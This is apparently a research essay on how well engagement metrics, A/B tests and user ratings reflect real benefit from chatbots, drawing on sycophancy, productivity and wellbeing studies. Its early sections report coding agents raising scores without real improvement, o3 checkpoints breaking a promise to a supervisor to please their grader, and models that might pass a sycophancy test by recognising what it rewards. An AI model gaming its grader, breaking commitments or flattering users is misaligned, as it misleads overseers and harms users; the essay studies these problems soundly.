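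Gaps between a score and real improvement tend to widen with more optimisation. *SpecBench* (2026) tested coding agents that repeatedly revised their work to raise a score. The score rose without any real improvement in 73.8% of evaluations on one set of tasks and 46.8% on another, and the gap grew as the agents got more steps.

### Models that side with their grader

A model can exploit a reward without any concept of being graded. A model that infers what its grader rewards and acts on that is more worrying. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows their intentions.

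The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions saved at different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

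| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If the late version had followed OpenAI's leadership, the two figures in its row would have been reversed. The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and leadership, while how it resolved conflicts between users and leadership changed little. The shift towards the grader was weaker and less consistent on two of the four main sets of tasks.

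These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The tests also covered only coding tasks and a few situations designed to check honesty. But the results come from a real company's training run, and they suggest that the deliberate kind of adversarial Goodhart anticipated in 2022 is now possible. A model being considered for launch could therefore pass an offline sycophancy test because it has recognised what the test rewards, then behave differently with users.

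### How much pressure does an A/B test exert?

One could reasonably object to applying all this to ordinary A/B testing. A launch decision supplies at most one bit of information, while a model has billions of parameters. If a company builds an update for other reasons and blocks it only when retention falls, the metric has hardly shaped the model's behaviour.

The objection weakens when a company chooses among many candidates for every release. Suppose it builds ten versions each time, the versions differ by chance in how much they flatter, and flattery correlates with the return rate at 0.3. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the company always launches the version with the highest return rate, each launch adds about 0.3 × 1.54, or 0.46, standard deviations of flattery. If each new set of candidates starts from the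 last winner and varies as much as the previous set, ten releases add about 4.6 standard deviations.

Meta's results also show that modest gains can accumulate quickly. If the measured effects of versions 8 to 15 all lasted and each version was compared with the one before, they compound to increases of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. The true totals are probably lower because noise inflates the measured effects of chosen versions. Some of the gain also came from new features such as image generation.

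Once users' reactions become training data, the objection no longer holds. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, and every suggestion it shows can produce a label. ChatGPT users shown paired responses also made millions of choices a day. With that much data, a model can learn fine distinctions even from a noisy signal, including which people respond to which kind of praise.

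The A/B test then offers less protection too. Its yes-or-no result is most useful when it comes from a measure that wasn't used to build the candidate model. For the homework team, that could be the share of pupils who solve the next problem alone, as long as the team keeps that measure out of training.

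## How far can users' own ratings be trusted?

The homework team could also ask pupils whether the tutor helped. The team can't tell from a message count whether a pupil is curious or confused, but most pupils know which they are. Asking only partly resolves the ambiguity of usage data, because most people never answer, and people can like advice that harms them, misjudge what a tool does for them, or choose something in the moment that they later wish they had skipped.

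### Ratings of flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattering advice affects people and how they rate it, in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the poster's actions or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it live, over eight turns, with a model that either supported or challenged them.

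The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after a flattering reply than after a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' answer | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
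| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the flattering adviser more. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply rated it lower than those who thought a person had, but were swayed just as much. Many called the flattering model "objective" or "fair", so asking users whether the advice was balanced might not have revealed the problem either.

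The experiments had no neutral condition, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from enjoying flattery and how much from disliking criticism. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the support may have been deserved. The main measure was what people said they were willing to do right after one conversation, not whether they made up. But the flattering version would have won an A/B test on ratings, trust and intention to return every time, much as OpenAI's April 2025 update did better on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and return visits.

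Feedback from a real product supports this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to Claude.ai interactions with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them in ways they would regret. Such interactions were a small share of the total, and the paper notes that some people may simply want to defer to the model.

### Developers who felt faster

People can also be wrong about effects that could be measured with a stopwatch. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval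 from 2% to 39%. The developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points on average, believing it had cut their time by roughly 20%. Their mistake is understandable, because they did each task only one way and had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI is likely to help most with those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit people willing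 to work without AI. METR (2026) thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

Later evidence is more favourable to AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared work records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and found that both assistants and agents raised coding productivity. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, gave everyone the same task so that participants couldn't withhold tasks from the study. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure the benefit over working without AI. Still, the 2025 slowdown was measured with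 tools that developers have since replaced, and a developer who now reports being faster with AI is probably right.

The size of the speedup is disputed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge that coding agents have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, but others at METR disagree. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and looked closely at seven who, on two or more questions, had reported at least a tenfold gain in the value of their work. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. The 40-point gap from 2025 shouldn't serve as a standard correction, though, because it comes from a single trial of 16 developers. METR, which ran the trial, knows of no other study that has compared a survey and an experiment on the same people and the same measure.

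Even a developer who reports accurately can describe only their own part of the work. In Chen and Stratton's data, code reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted AI agents. A developer may be delighted with the code they wrote with an agent while a colleague has to spend longer checking it, and a satisfaction prompt inside the coding tool won't reach that colleague.

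### Who answers

Users rarely rate anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. A model used to detect pleasure or frustration in what they typed found a signal in about 8% of turns, and seven times as many were negative as positive. Conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones, so a long session with this assistant was more often a bad sign than a good one.

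A low response rate does harm mainly when the people who respond aren't typical. Suppose pupils hold 100,000 conversations with the homework tutor in a week and are satisfied with 80,000 of them. They rate 0.5% of the conversations that satisfied them and 3% of those that didn't. The team receives 400 thumbs-up and 600 thumbs-down, so its dashboard shows 40% satisfaction when the true figure is 80%.

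Duan, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Online Survey Framework*, a paper from LinkedIn, give a formula for this error:

true average − respondents' average = (1 − *r*) × (non-respondents' average − respondents' average)

Here *r* is the response rate. For the tutor it is 1%, and the pupils who didn't click were satisfied with 80.4% of their conversations, so the error is 0.99 × (80.4 − 40), or 40 points. If the team collects clicks for ten weeks instead of one, it gets ten times as many ratings, but the error stays the same.

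The numbers for the tutor are invented, but errors of this size are plausible. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated users whose chance of clicking depended on the topic and on whether they were satisfied. The raw average differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 points. They used GPT-4's scores as the true quality, so the simulation tests how selective clicking distorts an average but provides little evidence about how real users behave.

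An A/B test removes part of the problem. If pupils in both groups have the same clicking habits, the version that satisfies more of them will still tend to get a higher share of thumbs-up. But a change can also alter those habits. Suppose a new version of the tutor praises pupils warmly, and those who are satisfied now click on 1% of conversations instead of 0.5%. The team gets 800 thumbs-up and 600 thumbs-down, so measured satisfaction rises from 40% to 57%, although pupils are satisfied with only as many conversations as before. Duan and colleagues also warn of the opposite case, in which people who dislike a redesign are especially keen to answer a survey about it.

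Ratings are sometimes biased because some groups of users answer more often than others. About 0.6% of people answered LinkedIn's survey inside its mobile app. In the United States, active job seekers answered at a rate of 0.96% and other members at 0.16%. The survey measured the net promoter score, which is the percentage of people who would warmly recommend a product minus the percentage who wouldn't. Job seekers' score was 22.1 points higher than other members'. If the two groups were equally large, job seekers would supply 86% of the answers and the overall score would be about 8 points too high.

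A higher response rate doesn't guarantee a representative sample. *Meeting Effectiveness and Inclusiveness in Remote Collaboration* (2021) describes a workplace survey with a 27% response rate. The company's call records showed that the meetings respondents described still differed from its meetings as a whole on measures such as the number of participants and the use of video.

### Impulse and considered preference

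Even if every user answered honestly, the team would still have to decide which of a person's wishes to ask about. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online content to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who has emptied the bowl may want a refill, or may hope the host takes it away. Even a well-meaning host may refill it if they go only by how much the guest has eaten.

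Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's preferences as the real ones. The user consumes items one at a time. Each has an average value *v* to the considered self and takes time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, the considered self wants to continue with probability *q*. Even when it has had enough, the impulsive self takes another item with probability *p*, which the paper calls "moreishness". The expected results are

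session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the part with *q* covers the time when the considered self still enjoys the session, and the part with *p* covers the time after that. If the net value would be negative, the considered self stays away altogether. With *W* = 1 and *v* = 1.5, the model gives these results:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Session length | Net value |
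|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 items | 5 |
| Holds the considered self's interest for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 items | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 items | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Both changes lengthen the session to 14 items, so they would look equally good in an A/B test on session length, even though one raises the net value by 40% and the other cuts it by 80%. The model also explains why heavy users sometimes quit abruptly. As content becomes more moreish, sessions get longer until the visit is no longer worthwhile, and then users stop visiting.

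A chatbot that ends its replies with a cliffhanger raises *p*, while one that explains things better raises *v* or *q*. Users could tell the company which happened, but they see the thumbs-up button beside the reply in the middle of the session, when the impulsive self may be the one clicking. The model's main assumption is also debatable, because someone who planned to study all evening and chatted instead hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

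Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

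Overall, readers slightly preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones, by 0.18. The engagement ranking also showed tweets that were angrier (0.47) and more hostile to political opponents (0.24), and these made readers feel worse about the other side. In Twitter's own A/B tests, this ranking made people spend more time on the site, so it did well on usage metrics.

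The researchers then built a third timeline for each person from the tweets that person said they wanted most. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side was about as common as before. Giving people what they say they want may therefore be better for their mood without being better for political debate. Milli and colleagues could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with a larger supply of civil tweets might do better. Their participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

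### Getting better answers

Despite these problems, ratings remain the most direct evidence of experience. Only the pupil knows whether an explanation felt patronising, and a model that scores the transcript has to infer it. In the audit of Twitter, asking users revealed that they disliked the political tweets, which time spent on the site did not show. METR's developers misjudged their speed, but their later reluctance to work without AI is evidence of what the work was like. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People report what they felt much more reliably than what caused it or what would have happened otherwise.

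A specific question helps users stay with what they know. In METR's survey, the median respondent said AI had made their work three times faster, but when the survey asked about the value of the work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. AI might let a researcher build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week, for example, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project. METR advises defining the quantity carefully and asking managers too, since they may give less biased answers. The homework team could replace "Is the tutor helpful?" with "Which step of this problem are you still unsure about?", which a pupil can answer without estimating how much they have learned.

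When to ask for a rating should depend on what is being rated. LinkedIn surveys people about a particular feature, such as search, soon after they use it, while they still remember the experience. But the value of advice about a quarrel depends on what happens next. Cheng and colleagues collected ratings immediately, so their experiments can't show whether people would have rated the flattering adviser lower after the quarrel had dragged on for a month. A company could test this by randomly assigning some users to answer at once and others two weeks later. Delayed ratings have weaknesses too. People forget details, and those who have left the product are hard to reach, even though they may have the most to complain about.

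Random sampling of users is easy to get wrong, because it can over-represent frequent users. If a company surveys 1% of the people who use a feature each day, someone who uses it on 20 days in a month has an 18% chance of being asked, while someone who uses it once has a 1% chance. LinkedIn avoids this by sampling people only the first time they use a feature in a month.

Even in a random sample, some people don't answer. LinkedIn therefore gives more weight to answers from groups that respond less, which lowered its app's score in the United States by about 6.5 points. This works if the people in each group who answer resemble those who don't. It would do little for the homework tutor, because dissatisfaction makes pupils click, whatever group they belong to. Morandi and Viswanathan reduced the error in their simulation to between 4 and 13 points, but only by giving their model rough figures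 for how often users give a thumbs-up and how far thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up. Without those figures, the error was still 22 to 33 points.

Asking fewer people and trying harder to get answers may be better. If the homework team picks 300 pupils at random, sends reminders and hears from 240, of whom 192 are satisfied, then between 64% and 84% of the 300 are satisfied, whatever the missing 60 think. With 1,000 clicks from 100,000 conversations, 400 of them positive, the same calculation gives a range of 0.4% to 99.4%. The small survey is far more informative, although its estimate for all pupils also carries some sampling error.

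The best check on ratings is to compare them with outcomes. The homework team could ask a random group of pupils how well they understand fractions and then give them a problem to solve alone. If earlier changes that raised the ratings also raised the share of correct solutions, the rating is a useful early signal. If they didn't, it shouldn't be a success metric, though it may still show whether pupils enjoy the lessons. Knowing about such comparisons might also help people judge themselves more accurately. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in its survey. METR leans towards thinking that knowing about the trial made the staff's estimates more accurate, but the staff may have overcorrected.

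When a chatbot is mainly for conversation, it can be hard to find an outcome to measure, and having someone else review the conversation is a weaker substitute. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that crowdworkers who reviewed conversations with that early public chatbot disagreed with 30% of users' likes and 21% of their dislikes. A reviewer can notice a false statement that the user missed, but can't overrule the user on whether the conversation was enjoyable. Effects on loneliness or wellbeing are even harder to check, because users' own answers are again the main evidence, and one answer at the end of a chat is weak evidence about the months that follow.

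## Do usage figures show whether people are better off in the long run?

According to Sigerson and colleagues, everyone at their workshop agreed that platforms put long-term business results first but can't run ordinary experiments long enough to measure them. Instead, they run short tests and extrapolate. A usage figure from a short test shows that people are better off in the long run only if short-run use predicts long-run use and long-run use correlates with wellbeing. The evidence is fairly good for the first link but thin and mixed for the second.

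### From one week to six months

A team typically has seven days of data on clicks, comments and return visits, and wants to know how a new ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later. Sigerson and colleagues think chatbot makers may face a similar problem when they change a model or its instructions.

The short-run measures are proxy metrics, and a surrogate index turns one or more of them into a prediction of the long-run outcome. Suppose the homework team wants to predict how many days a month pupils will be active half a year from now. It fits an equation to last year's records:

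active days in month six = 1 + 1.5 × (active days in week one) + 0.02 × (messages in week one)

In an A/B test, a new version of the tutor raises active days in week one by 0.1 per pupil and messages by 0.9. The index predicts a gain of 1.5 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9, or about 0.17 days a month.

The estimate of 1.5 is the weak point because keen pupils are active in both week one and month six. Last year's records would therefore show a strong link between early and later activity even if persuading a pupil to log in once more had no lasting effect. Researchers checked estimates of this kind against a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service. Many of the methods that relied on ordinary records gave biased answers, some with the wrong sign.

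The index is also reliable only if the proxies capture the whole long-run effect. If pupils fail a spring exam and their parents cancel, the team could hardly have predicted that from week-one messages. The index also varies less from pupil to pupil than the real outcome does, so its confidence intervals can be narrow even when the prediction is wrong.

Past experiments that ran for months are a better basis for the index, but a team needs at least as many of them as the index has components, and few companies have enough. Chance can also mislead. If the treatment group happens to include keener users, both its short-run and long-run results look better, so the two appear linked across experiments even if none of the changes had any effect. One remedy is to split each experiment's users in half at random, then measure short-run effects in one half and long-run effects in the other.

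These difficulties may partly explain why participants found it hard to improve on the simplest forecast, which they call an autosurrogate. It is the short-run effect on the target metric itself, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. The homework team would take the gain of 0.1 active days and scale it by how well such gains lasted in earlier long tests. If the target is an average over the whole period, the first week is already part of it. Managers can also understand an autosurrogate, whereas they tend to lose trust in an index when nobody can explain why it moved.

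Autosurrogates work less well when the target can't be measured over a short period or rarely happens. For example, a two-week test can't measure monthly active users, and few people book a holiday in any given week. Participants also expected autosurrogates to work less well for new products and for radical changes to existing ones. Replacing the model behind a chatbot may well count as a radical change.

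### How often the forecast is wrong

A review of 200 A/B tests at Netflix found that 95% would have led to the same launch decision at two weeks as at two months. Microsoft found no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

The 95% is a little less impressive than it sounds. When few tests find a winner, two decisions often agree simply because both are to do nothing. If 12% of tests led to a launch at each date, which is roughly Spotify's share of winning tests, two unrelated decisions would still agree 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²). But 95% is well above 79%, so the early result clearly helps predict the later one, although two months is not very long.

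The size of an effect changes more often than its direction. When Pinterest tested badges, the rise in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5% over time. Other effects grow. On social media, a change to content ranking takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect follows a simple exponential curve, the shape Google found when it varied the number of advertisements, the share visible after a week is

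1 − 2^(−7/30) = 15%

A guardrail that tolerates a 0.5% drop in daily users after one week could therefore let through an eventual drop of more than 3%. The team would make the wrong launch decision even though the one-week result correctly showed a decline.

### When lower quality looks better

Participants said reversals are more common in a few cases, including aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave. The best-documented cases involve quality signals, which are scores that rate an item, for instance as clickbait, regardless of who is looking at it. Ranking algorithms use these signals alongside predictions of what people will click. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the first two experiments below, and the third comes from Sigerson and colleagues.

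| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook used fewer quality signals for a random group of users | About 0.4% more items viewed after one month | Less overall activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent above the control group's after a year |

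A launch rule based on early usage would have rejected both improvements and favoured the feed with more clickbait. People click on a misleading headline straight away, but they open the app less often only after many disappointments. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Flattery in a chatbot may work the same way, but it would take a long experiment to find out.

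The published accounts give no confidence intervals and no size for the later effects. Cunningham and colleagues took Facebook's two-year result from one book and YouTube's figures from an account quoted in another.

Sigerson and colleagues suspect that the public literature overstates reversals because surprising results are more likely to be written about, but they acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence that reversals are rare. Long experiments are expensive, so companies reserve them for major changes. Teams also stop obviously bad changes early, so they seldom learn how those changes would have turned out in the long run. Short tests over-represent very active users and can miss anyone who doesn't open the product during the test.

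The evidence is weaker still for chatbots. Most published examples come from search, streaming, shopping and social media, and participants generally agreed that forecasts based on one kind of experiment can fail on another. A chatbot company would need to run its own long tests, and participants thought even a few would be worth running.

### From use to wellbeing

Every long-run outcome discussed so far has been a business figure, usually a usage count. Even years of high usage don't show whether people are better off. Several platforms have kept some users on a mostly chronological feed for long periods, and Cunningham and colleagues report that those users spend much less time on the platform and are less likely to stay. Ranking by predicted engagement therefore succeeds on long-run usage, but Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people angrier posts,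 and political posts they would rather not have seen.

Adding a wellbeing question to each A/B test rarely shows whether people are better off in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues say that ranking changes can alter how many users report a specific experience, such as harassment, but seldom shift satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect.

Three studies of chatbot users measured wellbeing more directly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial, part of a larger project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *Wellbeing and AI use* (Anthropic, 2 December 2026) matched survey answers with records of how people used Claude. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for a while.

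| | Fang and colleagues | Anthropic | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 981 adults | 2,192 Claude users, 624 of them surveyed twice | 625 ChatGPT users in the United States |
| Period | 28 days | March to September 2026 | Two weeks, with a follow-up two weeks later |
| What researchers randomised | Text or voice, and the type of conversation | Nothing | 14 days without AI assistants, or one day |
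| Who decided the amount of use | Participants, above a daily minimum | Participants | Researchers, during the days without AI |

### Heavier users in the OpenAI and MIT trial

Fang and colleagues asked people to chat with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for a month. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged about 28. People who spent more time were lonelier at the end of the month, saw less of other people, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores.

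The participants chose those extra minutes themselves, so the trial can't show that the minutes made them lonelier. Someone whose partner was away that month might have chatted more because they felt lonely. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the study had no group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

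People randomly assigned an expressive, "engaging" voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 minutes for those assigned text. Because assignment was random, the difference can be attributed to the voice, and an A/B test on usage would favor it by about 40%. Its effect on loneliness is less clear. The March 2025 version of the paper reports that people using either of the two voices were slightly less lonely than those using text, but only when it compares people who spent equal time. Since the voice made people talk for longer, that comparison matches typical voice users with people who typed for longer than usual, and the two groups may differ in other ways. The advantage also faded among people who used the chatbot a lot.

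### Deliberate use in Anthropic's study

Anthropic's participants rated their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. About 70% said life was going well or very well, much like the general public. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that none of the four scores had much relationship with how people used Claude.ai, whether measured by minutes, active days, number of conversations or length of time as a user. Heavier users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, reported slightly higher life satisfaction and capability. Income could explain that, since people with well-paid jobs may both use the tool more and be happier with their lives.

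A survey of about 2,000 people can usually detect a correlation as small as 0.06, so the Claude.ai result is good evidence against a sizeable linear link between use and wellbeing in this group. But the survey covered only people who were still using Claude, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) describes them as active, paying customers. It would have missed anyone who had quit because Claude made them miserable.

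The heaviest users didn't score significantly lower either, but this is weaker evidence because the top 1% of 2,192 people is only about 22. The study could reliably detect a difference only if these users were at least roughly 0.6 standard deviations worse off than everyone else.

How people approached AI mattered more. Anthropic scored "intentionality" with questions such as whether using AI was a considered choice, whether people could control how much they used it, and whether they sometimes reached for it out of habit. The score had a correlation of 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capability and 0.17 with life satisfaction. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is 13% for self-knowledge and only 3% for life satisfaction.

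Some of this probably comes from the questions themselves. People who say they rely on their own judgement, one of the self-knowledge items, will tend to say that their use of AI is a considered choice. Some people also give high ratings to everything. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, says that the links with capability and life satisfaction weakened when Anthropic allowed for this, while the other two remained fairly clear. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Anthropic suggests that people who feel cut off from others may open a chatbot by reflex when they could have asked a friend.

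Six months later, capability was the only score that had fallen significantly, from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, it fell by 0.27. Changes in how much people used Claude didn't explain the drop, and according to 凤凰网, those whose use had grown felt slightly more capable. September is when many young people start a new school or job, and without a comparison group of non-users, Anthropic couldn't tell whether AI contributed to the drop.

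The interviews raise doubts about the capability score. A quarter of the youngest group said at least one of their skills had got worse, compared with 7% of people aged 45 or over. But people who reported losing a skill, or handing it over to AI, did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others. Anthropic thinks they may be counting what they can do with AI as their own ability. A pupil who solves every problem with the homework tutor open could sincerely do the same, so even a direct question about capability can miss a loss of independence.

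Only 28% of the original group answered the second survey, and Anthropic wrote its own questions. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, told Al Jazeera that validated measures would have been fairly easy to use. Faisal reports that Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, noted the company's conflict of interest but said the results matched what he had seen.

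### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues asked one group to stop using AI and compared it with a control group that stopped for only one day, so that both groups had the experience of being asked to stop. Participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses for AI services and recorded any ChatGPT messages sent from other devices.

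Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group, which is a small effect. If one person from each group started out equally lonely, the person from the two-week group would end up less lonely about 53% of the time. The p-value of 0.03 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero. People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported, with no clear change in how long they worked.

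The researchers found no significant effect on mood or broader wellbeing. Two weeks may have been too short for an effect to appear, or the effect may have been too small to detect.

Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16. This is puzzling because ChatGPT's own usage data showed no significant difference between the groups by then, although the two-week group said they were using AI less. People in that group may have kept asking other people for help. Because everyone knew which group they were in, their answers may also have reflected a wish for their effort to have been worthwhile. It is hard to separate these explanations using a survey.

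Uneven dropout could also have skewed the results. Only 14% of the two-week group left before the final survey, compared with 26% of the control group, perhaps because the two-week group stood to earn $80 for abstaining and the control group less than $6. If the control participants who left were less lonely than those who stayed, the two-week group would look better than it should. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting the data to allow for dropout. That reduces the concern, but reweighting can only correct for differences they had measured.

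The sample was also unusual because all participants were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which rules out people who depend on it for their living.

### Why the results differ

Only the experiment by Zhao and colleagues can show that using AI at all affects loneliness, because it is the only one of these studies that randomly assigned some people to go without AI. The study by Fang and colleagues can show the effects of voice and topic. Anthropic's study can't show cause and effect, but it covers a longer period and has detailed records of real use.

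The studies can be reconciled. Suppose that having an assistant at hand makes every user 0.1 standard deviations lonelier because they stop asking colleagues small questions, whether they use it for 15 minutes a day or three hours. Time spent with it and loneliness would then be uncorrelated, as Anthropic found for relationships, yet taking the assistant away would still reduce loneliness. Zhao and colleagues found some support for this. The benefit of stopping did not depend on how long people normally spent with AI each day, but it was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, who may have got more used to asking AI first.

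The interviews are also consistent with this. In Anthropic's study, 7% of the 578 people interviewed about their relationships said they had begun turning to AI instead of other people, while 48% saw no change. In the two-week group, about 8% of written answers mentioned asking people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. An effect concentrated in such a minority would look small on average. Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average, since 10% of Anthropic's interviewees said AI helped them work through feelings or understand others.

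The link between time and loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT trial probably has more to do with who was chatting and why. The trial recruited people to have conversations, many about personal matters, so those who went well beyond five minutes may have wanted company. Someone who uses Claude at work may spend extra minutes because they have a large project. A company that serves both groups can't interpret its total usage without knowing how much comes from each.

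The small effect also explains why wellbeing rarely shows up in product tests. To detect an effect of *d* standard deviations with 80% power, a simple comparison needs about 16/*d*² people in each group. The whole effect of giving up AI is 0.10 standard deviations, which would take 1,600 people in each group to detect. Zhao and colleagues needed fewer because they surveyed the same people repeatedly. If the effect were proportional to use, a new feature that changes AI use by 5% might change loneliness by 0.005 standard deviations. A team would then need 640,000 answers in each group. At the 0.6% response rate of LinkedIn's mobile survey, it would have to ask more than 100 million users per group.

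To measure wellbeing, a team would do better to survey a long-running holdout group, where the effects of many changes add up, than to ask about it in every launch test. It could also pay a random sample of users to stop using the product for a few weeks. Either design would measure users' average wellbeing but could miss severe distress in a few.

### More days of use, no better diet

The clearest way to check whether engagement tracks a benefit is to measure both in the same randomised experiment. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) did this with a chatbot that helped people follow their diet goals. For seven weeks in 2024, 26 people used a basic version that sent prewritten comments on their food diaries, 27 used a version in which a language model reworded the comments, and 28 used the full version, which also offered counselling about problems such as eating under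 stress.

In a separate test before the live trial, raters preferred about 65% of the language model's reworded messages to the originals and judged 72% of them more natural. In the trial, use of the basic version fell from 5.3 days a week to 4.4, while use of the full version rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.1. The difference in days of use was statistically significant (p = 0.02). A company that used active days as its success metric would probably have launched the counselling feature.

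The full version did not consistently improve people's diets and had no significant effect on mood. Of 18 comparisons between groups on calories and nutrients, one was significant, which is about what chance alone would produce. Some users found the advice generic. One objected that a message describing snacking as a way to fuel the body could encourage bad habits.

Even the gain in use may have had little to do with the counselling. The chatbot offered counselling to the full group every Friday, and a weekly reminder could easily account for a gap of three-quarters of a day per week. Li and colleagues discount the result partly for this reason. Participants were also given vouchers for taking part and told to use the chatbot at least five times a week, so how often they used it is a poor guide to how much they valued it.

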